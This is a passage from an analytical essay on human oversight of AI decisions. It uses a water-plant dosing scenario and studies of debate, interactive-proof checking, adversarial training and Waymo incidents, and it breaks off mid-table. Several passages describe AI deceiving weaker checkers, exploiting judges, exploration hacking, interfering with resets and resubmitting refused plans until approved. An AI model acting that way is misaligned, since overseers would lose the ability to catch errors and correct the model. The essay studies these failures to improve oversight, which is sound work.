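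Because harmful plans are rare, most of the plans she refuses are good. Starting from a d of 0.6 and an s of 0.7, raising s by 0.1 lowers the entry point from 24.5 to 16.3, whereas raising d by 0.1 lowers it only to 21. At very high stakes, raising d helps more, since it lifts the upper limit to about 114, compared with 98 for the same increase in s. So it matters whether a form of help improves d or s, and a study that reports only overall accuracy may not show which.

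### What the early experiments left open

Bowman and colleagues ran one of the first tests of assisted judgement in 2022, with ten people. Five answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. All could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This was encouraging because Bowman and colleagues had intended plain conversation as a trivial baseline for better methods to improve on.

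Three years later, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged one or none. That may be partly because hard questions lead to long conversations. But it also fits a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. Someone who does this can score higher than either they or the assistant would alone, without ever noticing an error by the assistant. The advantage over the assistant comes from knowing things it doesn't, so it should shrink as models learn more.

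Early experiments on debate usually compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were wrong more often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models to judge strong ones on a wide range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

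*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) takes the contrast to suggest that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence and passing it on. Such help would be useful at a water plant, where a debater could point the engineer to a valve log she hadn't thought to open. It would be less useful for the chemistry, where the difficulty is understanding what is already on her screen.

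The comparison also favored debate. Most of these experiments told the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed it would do badly. An AI installed in a plant is presumably right much more than half the time. Open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model as the consultant.

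### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an OpenAI model that had got three of the four right when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

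The participants scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model itself scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better if they had accepted its answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a gap too small to count as an overall benefit. But an exploratory analysis found a clear advantage for the two-sided arguments on the questions the model got wrong.

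Accuracy isn't quite the right measure for a request for judgement, though, because it treats rejecting a right answer as just as bad as accepting a wrong one. That is the only reason the participants scored below the model. Each of them saw one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, so d was 0.375. The overall score then implies an s of about 0.82, which makes d + s about 1.2, so their judgements did carry information. At a plant where 2 per cent of plans are harmful, asking people this good would be worthwhile if the harm from a bad plan were more than about 23 times the benefit lost by rejecting a good one.

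That estimate of d is probably generous. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand, but it supported the right answer when the participant talked to it. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that has consistent mistaken beliefs or deceives competently.

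The other experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them test its answer. That group scored 73 per cent and the rest scored 74. Ten people who worked without AI averaged 73 per cent, and two of them, who scored 90 and 88 per cent, beat all 106 freelancers.

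Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. The freelancers' confidence points to a deeper problem, because after their research they were surer of the AI's answer than before, including when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The freelancers knew that the AI was usually right, and may have grown more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one of its claims. In the same way, the engineer could easily become more confident in the whole dosing sequence after confirming the AI's claim that the storage tank holds several hours' supply, even though the north main bypasses the tank.

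### People who judge debates

Debate is meant to counter this bias, because an opponent has a reason to point out flawed claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

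With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. The debate group started below chance because Carro and colleagues designed the topics so that about half of the judges would begin with a mistaken general belief. It therefore had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the p-value was 1.0, so there is no statistical evidence that it did.

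When a person chooses between two statements without knowing which one the AI prefers, d and s both equal the person's accuracy. The sum of d and s after a debate was therefore about 1.15, so debate narrowly made an unanswerable query answerable. At the plant, such a judge would be worth asking only if the harm were more than 36 times as large as the lost benefit.

When several people read the debate and cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which would lower the required ratio to 26. But voting helps only if the voters don't all make the same mistakes, and a shared assistant may cause them to. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish that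 the critique anchored the raters, but a plant that has a whole panel read one AI report might get fewer independent opinions than the panel has members.

Among model judges, debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar models discussed the debate, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did, even when the correct minority was more confident than the majority. An overseer who relied on a committee of identical models could lose the one correct objection this way.

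### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution, and another copy of that model acts as the critic, stating whether it agrees and why. Neither copy has to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong. The experiments tested whether these labels could serve as a training reward, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers.

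The table compares debate with open consultancy by the gain in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Strong model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
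| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

Debate worked despite a wide capability gap. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet with a critic's help it became much better at judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The benefit depended on whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided, which it could not do in the two pairs that gained nothing.

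The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the pairs that gained, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 78 per cent of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, when it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

Where debate did help, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before, so d rose by up to 0.1 and s stayed about the same. For an engineer with a d of 0.6 and an s of 0.7, a 0.1 rise in d would lower the required ratio from 24.5 to about 21. This improvement is modest, and it would matter most where the harm is extremely severe.

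These judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so in effect they adopted its judgement. This means help can let the engineer judge about as well as her best critic, but no better. Debate can improve her judgement only if an available critic understands storm water better than she does, and the plant then has to trust that this critic is trying to find faults.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs of models can suggest a rule but not establish it. Their judges could also test a proposed program on an example or compare a proposed rule with the puzzle. The engineer can test parts of a dosing plan this way, but not the claim that the river will behave tonight as the AI expects.

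### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the system being overseen gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to supervise the other, the Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, the Guard judges between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for deliberately hidden faults in a program. In Wargames, it tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping its developer.

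Each model received an Elo rating, the scale that chess uses, for each role. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard that trails by 400 points wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a general rating based on which chatbots people prefer. In most games, skill rose with general ability, but at different rates for the two roles. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but did not win more often as debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the side hiding the faults more than the side looking for them.

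A developer could also put intermediate models between a weak overseer and a strong system, so that each model supervises the next. This helps only if the game already favours the overseer. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 points. An overseer 400 points weaker than the system then wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 52 per cent. Without the built-in advantage, supervising the system directly succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and adding the intermediate model lowers that to 6 per cent.

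For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best such chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 in Mafia, 10.0 in Backdoor Code and 9.4 in Wargames. Success falls further as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest rate, but random guessing would also pick the right side of a single debate half the time.

Even Debate's favourable trend may be misleading. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers beforehand instead of getting better at weighing arguments. The engineer can't count on her task staying equally hard, because a more capable AI will tend to bring her harder plans. All the Guards were also language models, so the results provide little direct evidence about a person's chances.

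### Moving a debate into the control room

Most of these researchers study assisted judges to get better labels for training. The same debate has to meet stricter demands when the engineer reads it while the AI waits for her answer.

The most obvious change at decision time is that a single answer has to be right. Suppose 101 raters judge the same plan during training, and each is right 57.6 per cent of the time, like the people in Carro and colleagues' debates. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. The engineer gives only one verdict, so the town has a 57.6 per cent chance of getting the right answer. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share, but the developer at least has time to look for one.

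Wrong refusals also do more harm on a live query than in training. Elasky and colleagues note that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only withholds some encouragement, so a cautious judge is reasonable in training. On a live query, the town loses that night's benefit whenever the engineer refuses a good plan. Because harmful plans are so rare, these losses largely determine whether asking her was worthwhile.

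The live queries are also the unfamiliar ones. This has an advantage, because an AI that asks about the right plans sends the engineer a larger share of harmful ones. If one queried plan in five is harmful, instead of one in fifty, the factor of 49 in the earlier formula becomes 4. An engineer with a d of 0.6 and an s of 0.7 is then worth asking once the harm is more than twice the lost benefit. But the same selection may well lower d and s. If the water is as unfamiliar to the critic as to the engineer, Elasky and colleagues' condition fails.

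A live query also reveals the AI's opinion. During training, a developer can show raters two answers without saying which one the model would choose. The engineer knows which plan the AI chose, because it is asking for permission to carry it out. Recchia and colleagues expect that knowing the AI's view will bias a judge before any debate begins, and think that being able to guess it may be enough. The plant could show her the AI's plan and the ordinary dose side by side without labels, but she would recognise the ordinary dose and so know which plan was the AI's.

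Time may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The debates that Carro and colleagues used were at most 600 words long, which the engineer could read in about three minutes. She may not need the whole debate, because in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit. On the pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes an even less demanding arrangement, in which a second model monitors a person's conversation with an AI and, after each turn, either sends the person a private warning or stays silent. The engineer would still need just as long to find and read the valve log, and if she skips that step, she is behaving like the judges who only summarised.

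The debaters also need training in debate. Irving and colleagues argued that telling the truth is the best strategy for systems trained to win in front of a careful judge. Instructing two ordinary models to argue at decision time doesn't give them that training. Carro and colleagues used models without this training, and told each side to keep to one line of argument because they worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position.

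Training debaters has had mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which self-play made judges more accurate, and a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters that had learned to do this would also do it in the control room. A plant therefore can't use live debate to avoid the training problem, because live debate depends on much of that problem already being solved.

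### Questioning a single AI

Even if the engineer has only one AI to talk to, she could limit how often it misleads her by accepting its claims only on the basis of things she has checked herself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts an idea from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a weak verifier. The paper's limit applies to each individual claim, so she can use it for a live query, which she couldn't do with an average over many labels.

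In their main example, an AI has drawn up a conference timetable and claims that it contains no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the conference organiser writes out every requirement the timetable has to meet, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The timetable and the records stay fixed throughout.

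Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check which the organiser carries out correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q).

She keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and she rejects the claim if any check fails. She accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is prepared to take, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

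The chance that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI answers. For a false claim, the chance of passing each round is at most q̄, and passing multiplies the total by 1/q̄, so the total cannot grow on average. When δ is 5 per cent, she requires a total of 20. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

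A true claim can also fail if the AI gives an inadequate answer or the organiser makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of a true claim passing is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the AI answers adequately and the chance that the organiser checks correctly. More rounds therefore protect her better against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail.

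The method works best when a quick check is likely to expose any error. A person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which reveals a wrong answer at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, which uses assumed rates of human error, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication once takes the same total effort but limits false acceptance only to 6.2 per cent, because people make more slips on a long calculation.

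The result is much worse for the timetable. If it has 100 requirements and the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, each passed check adds so little evidence that she needs 332 of them to reach a total of 20. The guarantee for a sound timetable then almost disappears, because it requires her to complete 332 checks without an error. Checking the whole list twice would work better. It takes 200 checks and, if her errors are independent, misses a single conflict about one time in a hundred. A dosing plan that is safe in 511 stretches of pipe and unsafe in one would require more than 1,500 faultless random checks, so the protocol does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments that also affects debate.

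The limit on false acceptance no longer holds if the organiser lets the conversation decide which entries she checks, because the AI can steer her away from the conflict. Zhang and colleagues allow her to follow her suspicions only if she reserves a fixed chance in each round for a random draw from the full list. The limit also fails if the estimate of c is too optimistic. That estimate has to hold at every point in every review, even against an AI that gives accurate answers but makes them hard to compare. An average success rate from a study of many people wouldn't establish that.

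Revised claims create another gap. If the organiser refuses a timetable and the AI submits a new one, the new review has its own 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim. If the AI submits 20 false claims and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is accepted is 64 per cent. An AI that keeps adjusting a refused dosing plan until the engineer approves it would exploit this gap.

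The claim must also have a definite answer that the records can settle. "Every pump stays within its rated speed" qualifies, but "This sequence will make tonight's water safe" does not, because it is a prediction about a river in a state nobody has seen, and the plant has no complete list of the ways the prediction might be false.

No people have tried the protocol yet. Zhang and colleagues studied simpler conversations between language models, in which one model answers a question and another challenges the answer, then accepts or rejects it. The checking models used neither random checks nor an evidence threshold, so the results don't test the guarantee. But we can calculate a d and an s from them if we count an answer as approved only when the checker accepts it unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is even harder.

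| Answering model | Checking model | Questions | d | s | d + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.37 |

Haiku also resisted deliberate deception fairly well on GPQA Diamond. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and asked it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 cases. Those are only two strategies, though, and a guarantee has to cover every strategy the AI might use.

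On the harder questions, the same pair of models fell from a total of 1.52 to 0.93, which is no better than guessing. The capability gap between Sonnet and Haiku was the same in both tests, so a checker that does well on ordinary questions may do badly on the ones that prompt an AI to ask for help. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger checker, still gave useful verdicts on the harder questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to test the difficult claims and so challenged only the parts it half understood. Similarly, an engineer who knows pumps and valves but not chemistry might question the AI closely about the equipment, get good answers, and then approve the chemistry without having checked it.

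## Errors that cannot be corrected afterwards

If the engineer approves a bad dosing plan, labeling it as bad the next morning can protect the town on later nights, but not the people who have already drunk the water. One argument for deference is therefore that training controls how an AI behaves on average, while only a check before the action can stop a single irreversible error.

### When mistakes are cheap

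Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes when it is enough to correct errors afterwards. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. When the river changes, the AI may dose badly for a while, but it adapts as the developer keeps adding data from the new nights to its training set. Nobody has to foresee the difficult cases, because the AI learns from the ones that arise.

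Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, supposing the AI behaves well ever afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an equally capable AI that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. No AI can lose more than ρ × T in total, so, ignoring constants, the bound is informative only once T exceeds k². T passes k² after 15 days if the plant retrains its AI every hour, or every 360 pump adjustments, but after nearly 24 years if it retrains once a day.

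The argument also requires an objective that scores every decision correctly, and the proof covers only a simple class of models that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks in practice.

None of this helps when ρ is very large. A ten-second pump adjustment might waste a few pence of coagulant. But if one decision can poison the town, good behaviour later doesn't undo the harm, so ρ includes all the harm that follows. A bound of even one ρ then allows the disaster. Settings like this are high-stakes. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano imagines an AI that performs well except that, in one decision out of every quadrillion, it decides to start killing people, which would leave its average score almost perfect.

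Christiano groups such rare failures with failures in unfamiliar conditions. In both, the AI encounters a case it never encountered in training, either because the world has changed or because the AI has run long enough for something unlikely to come up.

Christiano likes this way of dividing the problem because the stakes depend on where the AI works, not on how its developer built it. The plant could lower them without changing the AI, for instance by holding treated water in a tank until the laboratory has tested it. If the AI then chose a bad dose, the plant would lose only a tank of water. But low stakes don't guarantee safety. He describes a world in which every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand the pieces, things can still go badly wrong, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody recognises.

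### What a label protects

A label on a harmful action can change only what the AI does next, and under random review the label may not arrive for a very long time. The essay on Arbital about counterfactual oversight suggests consulting a person on about one decision in 100,000. Suppose a certain dangerous kind of action occurs 100 times. The expected number of reviews is

100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001,

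so there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody looks at any of them.

Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* makes a similar calculation for a review rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an AI guaranteed to make only "one" mistake can still make, on average, 99 bad decisions that get no feedback before one is marked as bad. The table extends the calculation to other rates, assuming that the AI stops as soon as one decision is marked as bad.

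| Share of decisions reviewed | Expected reviews of 100 dangerous actions | Chance that nobody reviews any of the 100 | Average number of dangerous actions before the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.003% | 10 |
| All | 100 | 0% | 1 |

Adding reviewers can reduce the last column to one but never to zero, so at least one bad action happens before it is corrected. That is acceptable if the action only wastes coagulant, since the loss is small compared with what is learned, but if it poisons the town, the correction comes too late to prevent the harm.

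Reviewing actions before they are taken doesn't help much if people still choose which ones to review at random. An engineer who reviews one random plan in 100,000 will almost certainly miss the dangerous one. *Handling adversarial errors* gives the example of an AI asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. A trainer checks the answer by repeatedly halving the range, as in the debate about counting primes, but follows a random half each time, with no opponent to point out the false one. If the AI is wrong only about the number 1, its final answer is always wrong, but the trainer has only one chance in 8,000 of reaching the error. Christiano concludes that trainers need a way to focus on the cases most likely to be surprising. An AI can help them do this by asking for help when it is unsure, as long as it notices that the case is unusual.

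### A safety case that leaves out high-stakes uses

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline such an argument for an AI trained by debate. The AI does research inside an AI company, and they worry it might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre.

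The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What it rests on | In a high-stakes setting |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Training | Does not depend on the stakes |
| An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases | The design of the debate and the quality of human judgements during training | Does not depend on the stakes |
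| The share of errors stays below a limit, ε, during use | Continued training on the AI's live answers and actions | Fails, because one error may do the damage before any retraining |
| Errors at rate ε can't add up to an unacceptable outcome | The setting, including the offline datacentre and regular resets | Fails by definition |

The last claim depends on how many bad actions a disaster requires. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1 per cent, so it makes ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, sabotage that takes 50 bad actions is practically impossible, while sabotage that takes only one is practically certain.

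Errors may not be independent, though. An AI that made no errors in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth would have the same average rate and would succeed in a fifth of its runs. Buhl and colleagues recognise this danger and assume that each error does as much harm as possible. The continued training therefore has to keep the error rate low in each run as well as on average. The resets are meant to stop an AI from spreading a plot over several runs, although Buhl and colleagues concede that the AI might interfere with the resets.

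Even this low-stakes design includes a check before the most consequential step, the use of the finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the company accepts it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. A true paper with a 95 per cent chance of passing each debate has a 77 per cent chance of passing all five. However, if the judges all tend to miss the same kind of error, a false paper with that error may be about as likely to pass five debates as one.

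The sketch excludes any use in which a few bad actions could cause an unacceptable outcome, so it would not cover an AI that can send water straight to the town. It also excludes extremely superhuman AIs and questions that depend on value judgements. Buhl and colleagues say the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems, and they call the whole argument weak with current techniques. One large gap is that nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying a strategy during training so that training can't reinforce it.

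For high-stakes uses, they suggest applying the debate and retraining to candidate actions before the AI carries any of them out. That might repair the third claim, but it would only partly repair the fourth. It is a substantial concession to the argument for deference, because it moves oversight to just before the action, although the AI would wait for the outcome of a debate instead of calling the engineer. They also hope that people misjudge severe errors less often than minor ones, so that the errors training misses do little harm. Nobody has shown this, and they are far from confident in either idea.

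### Looking for rare failures in advance

Developers can train an AI against a disaster before one has happened. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) considers an AI that has no time to consult anyone while it acts. During training, though, a judge can look at any imagined sequence of events and say whether the AI's behaviour would be catastrophic. If developers could search every possible environment, they could find each case in which the AI fails, add it to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until no such case was left.

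There are far too many possible environments to search them all, so adversarial training instead uses an opponent that tries to find failures. At the plant, the opponent might simulate a flood with a stuck chlorine sensor. If the AI poisons the simulated town, the opponent gets a reward and the AI gets a penalty. Once the opponent has failed a set number of times in a row, the AI starts work on the real river.

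Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a second model had to block any continuation that injured a character. Contractors looked for injuries that the blocking model would let through, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Afterwards, contractors with a special search tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13 minutes for the original model. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures were also milder, but a system is still not very reliable if an attacker can find a failure in half an hour.

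Ordinary tests could not show the improvement. On about 100,000 ordinary examples, including 2,447 injuries, the blocking model missed two injuries before adversarial training and two after it. Either result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1 in 400. The model also rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples. Because it screened each continuation before anyone saw it, the researchers had in effect used adversarial training to improve a check made before the action.

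The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways this kind of search can miss a catastrophe: users may encounter situations the searchers never considered, attackers may search harder than the developer did, and an AI that suspects it is in training may behave well on purpose. The center would like to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the network's internal structure, without having to find an example. If a catastrophe required 20 independent features to be active at once, and each was active 1 per cent of the time, the chance would be 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by testing. So far, the center's methods have not beaten simpler ones based on clever sampling.

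Forecasting from tests has made more progress. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each of several hundred requests and studied how the highest value rises as the number of requests grows. Suppose the highest chance is 10^−8 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000. Their rule assumes that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same factor, here a half, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 requests and 10^−1 for 100,000.

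Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk over 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

These results let a developer learn about failures that its tests are too small to reveal, which is a good answer to the objection that training controls only averages. But Jones and colleagues assume that requests in use come from the same source as those in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests under a similar condition. The study used 309 requests, each in 25 paraphrases, and randomly split the resulting 7,725 into an evaluation set and a set that represented later use. Many of the "unseen" requests were therefore probably rewordings of requests in the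 evaluation set. A storm unlike any in the plant's records would differ from past cases in more than wording, and the plant cannot learn from either study how often its AI will fail in one.

Adversarial training also needs a judge who can recognise a catastrophe. Christiano accepts that a powerful AI may take disastrous actions that look harmless to a human judge, and says the judge should be a team of people and AIs more competent than the system in training. Scalable oversight therefore has to work before adversarial training can. If neither the opponent nor the judge knows that a contaminant reacts with chlorine, the judge will never penalise the mistake, even over thousands of practice floods.

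### When the check misses the danger

The engineer's check has the same weakness, since she can refuse a plan on the night only if she, or whoever helps her, recognises the danger. A company with 350 plants, each of which carries out one plan a night, would use 127,750 plans a year. If training leaves one disastrous plan in every 100,000, the company can expect about 1.3 disasters a year. Let a be the chance that the AI asks about a disastrous plan, and d the chance that the engineer then refuses it. The expected number falls to

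1.3 × (1 − a × d).

If a is 0.5 and d is 0.6, the figure is about 0.9 a year. If both are 0.9, it is about 0.25. Training that made disastrous plans ten times rarer would bring the figure down to 0.13 even without a check. So although only a check can stop an error that the trained AI is about to make, better training may prevent more such errors than a good check would.

The company would have trouble verifying that its training was that good. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in a million is disastrous, it would need about three million tests without a failure, under conditions that match real use. The engineer can stop a bad plan whether or not anyone has estimated how common such plans are. This is a strong reason to keep the engineer's check where errors are irreversible, even if its estimated contribution is smaller than that of training.

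Driverless cars provide some evidence from actual use. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its vehicles in December 2025. Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that school year that its cars had illegally passed a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had already updated its software on 17 November and believed that its cars then handled stopped school buses better than human drivers do. But the Austin school district told regulators of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem.

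The correction may still have reduced the rate, since these reports don't include how many stopped buses the cars met. But each pass was over before anyone could learn from it. The company could keep learning this way only as long as no car hit a child, because the same kind of mistake can do little harm many times and then cause harm that can't be undone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board describes an incident in Austin in which a self-driving car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The case is awkward for supporters of deference because the AI stopped in time and sent a relevant question that needed no expertise to answer, but the human's answer led it to commit a violation. One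 incident isn't enough to estimate how often remote assistants make such mistakes, and the published account doesn't include the occasions on which they prevented one.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, because the traffic lights were out. One car on a quiet street can usually stop and wait for help without causing harm, but many cars stopping at once can obstruct a city that is already dealing with an emergency. A water company would face a similar problem if all its plants shut down in the same flood, because a town would have treated water only until its tanks ran out.

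## Whether the AI asks when it should, and how often people can answer

In the Austin school-bus incident, the car at least stopped and sent a question. An AI can also carry on without asking, or ask so often that nobody reads its questions carefully. Both errors depend on the same threshold. Suppose the water plant's AI scores its doubt about each plan and calls the engineer when the score passes the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the AI asks about more of the harmful plans, but also about many more good ones. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 plans, 20 of them harmful, and allows 15 minutes per answer.

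| Level of doubt at which the AI asks | Harmful plans it asks about | Harmful plans it doesn't ask about | Questions about good plans | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 12 | 100 | 27 hours |
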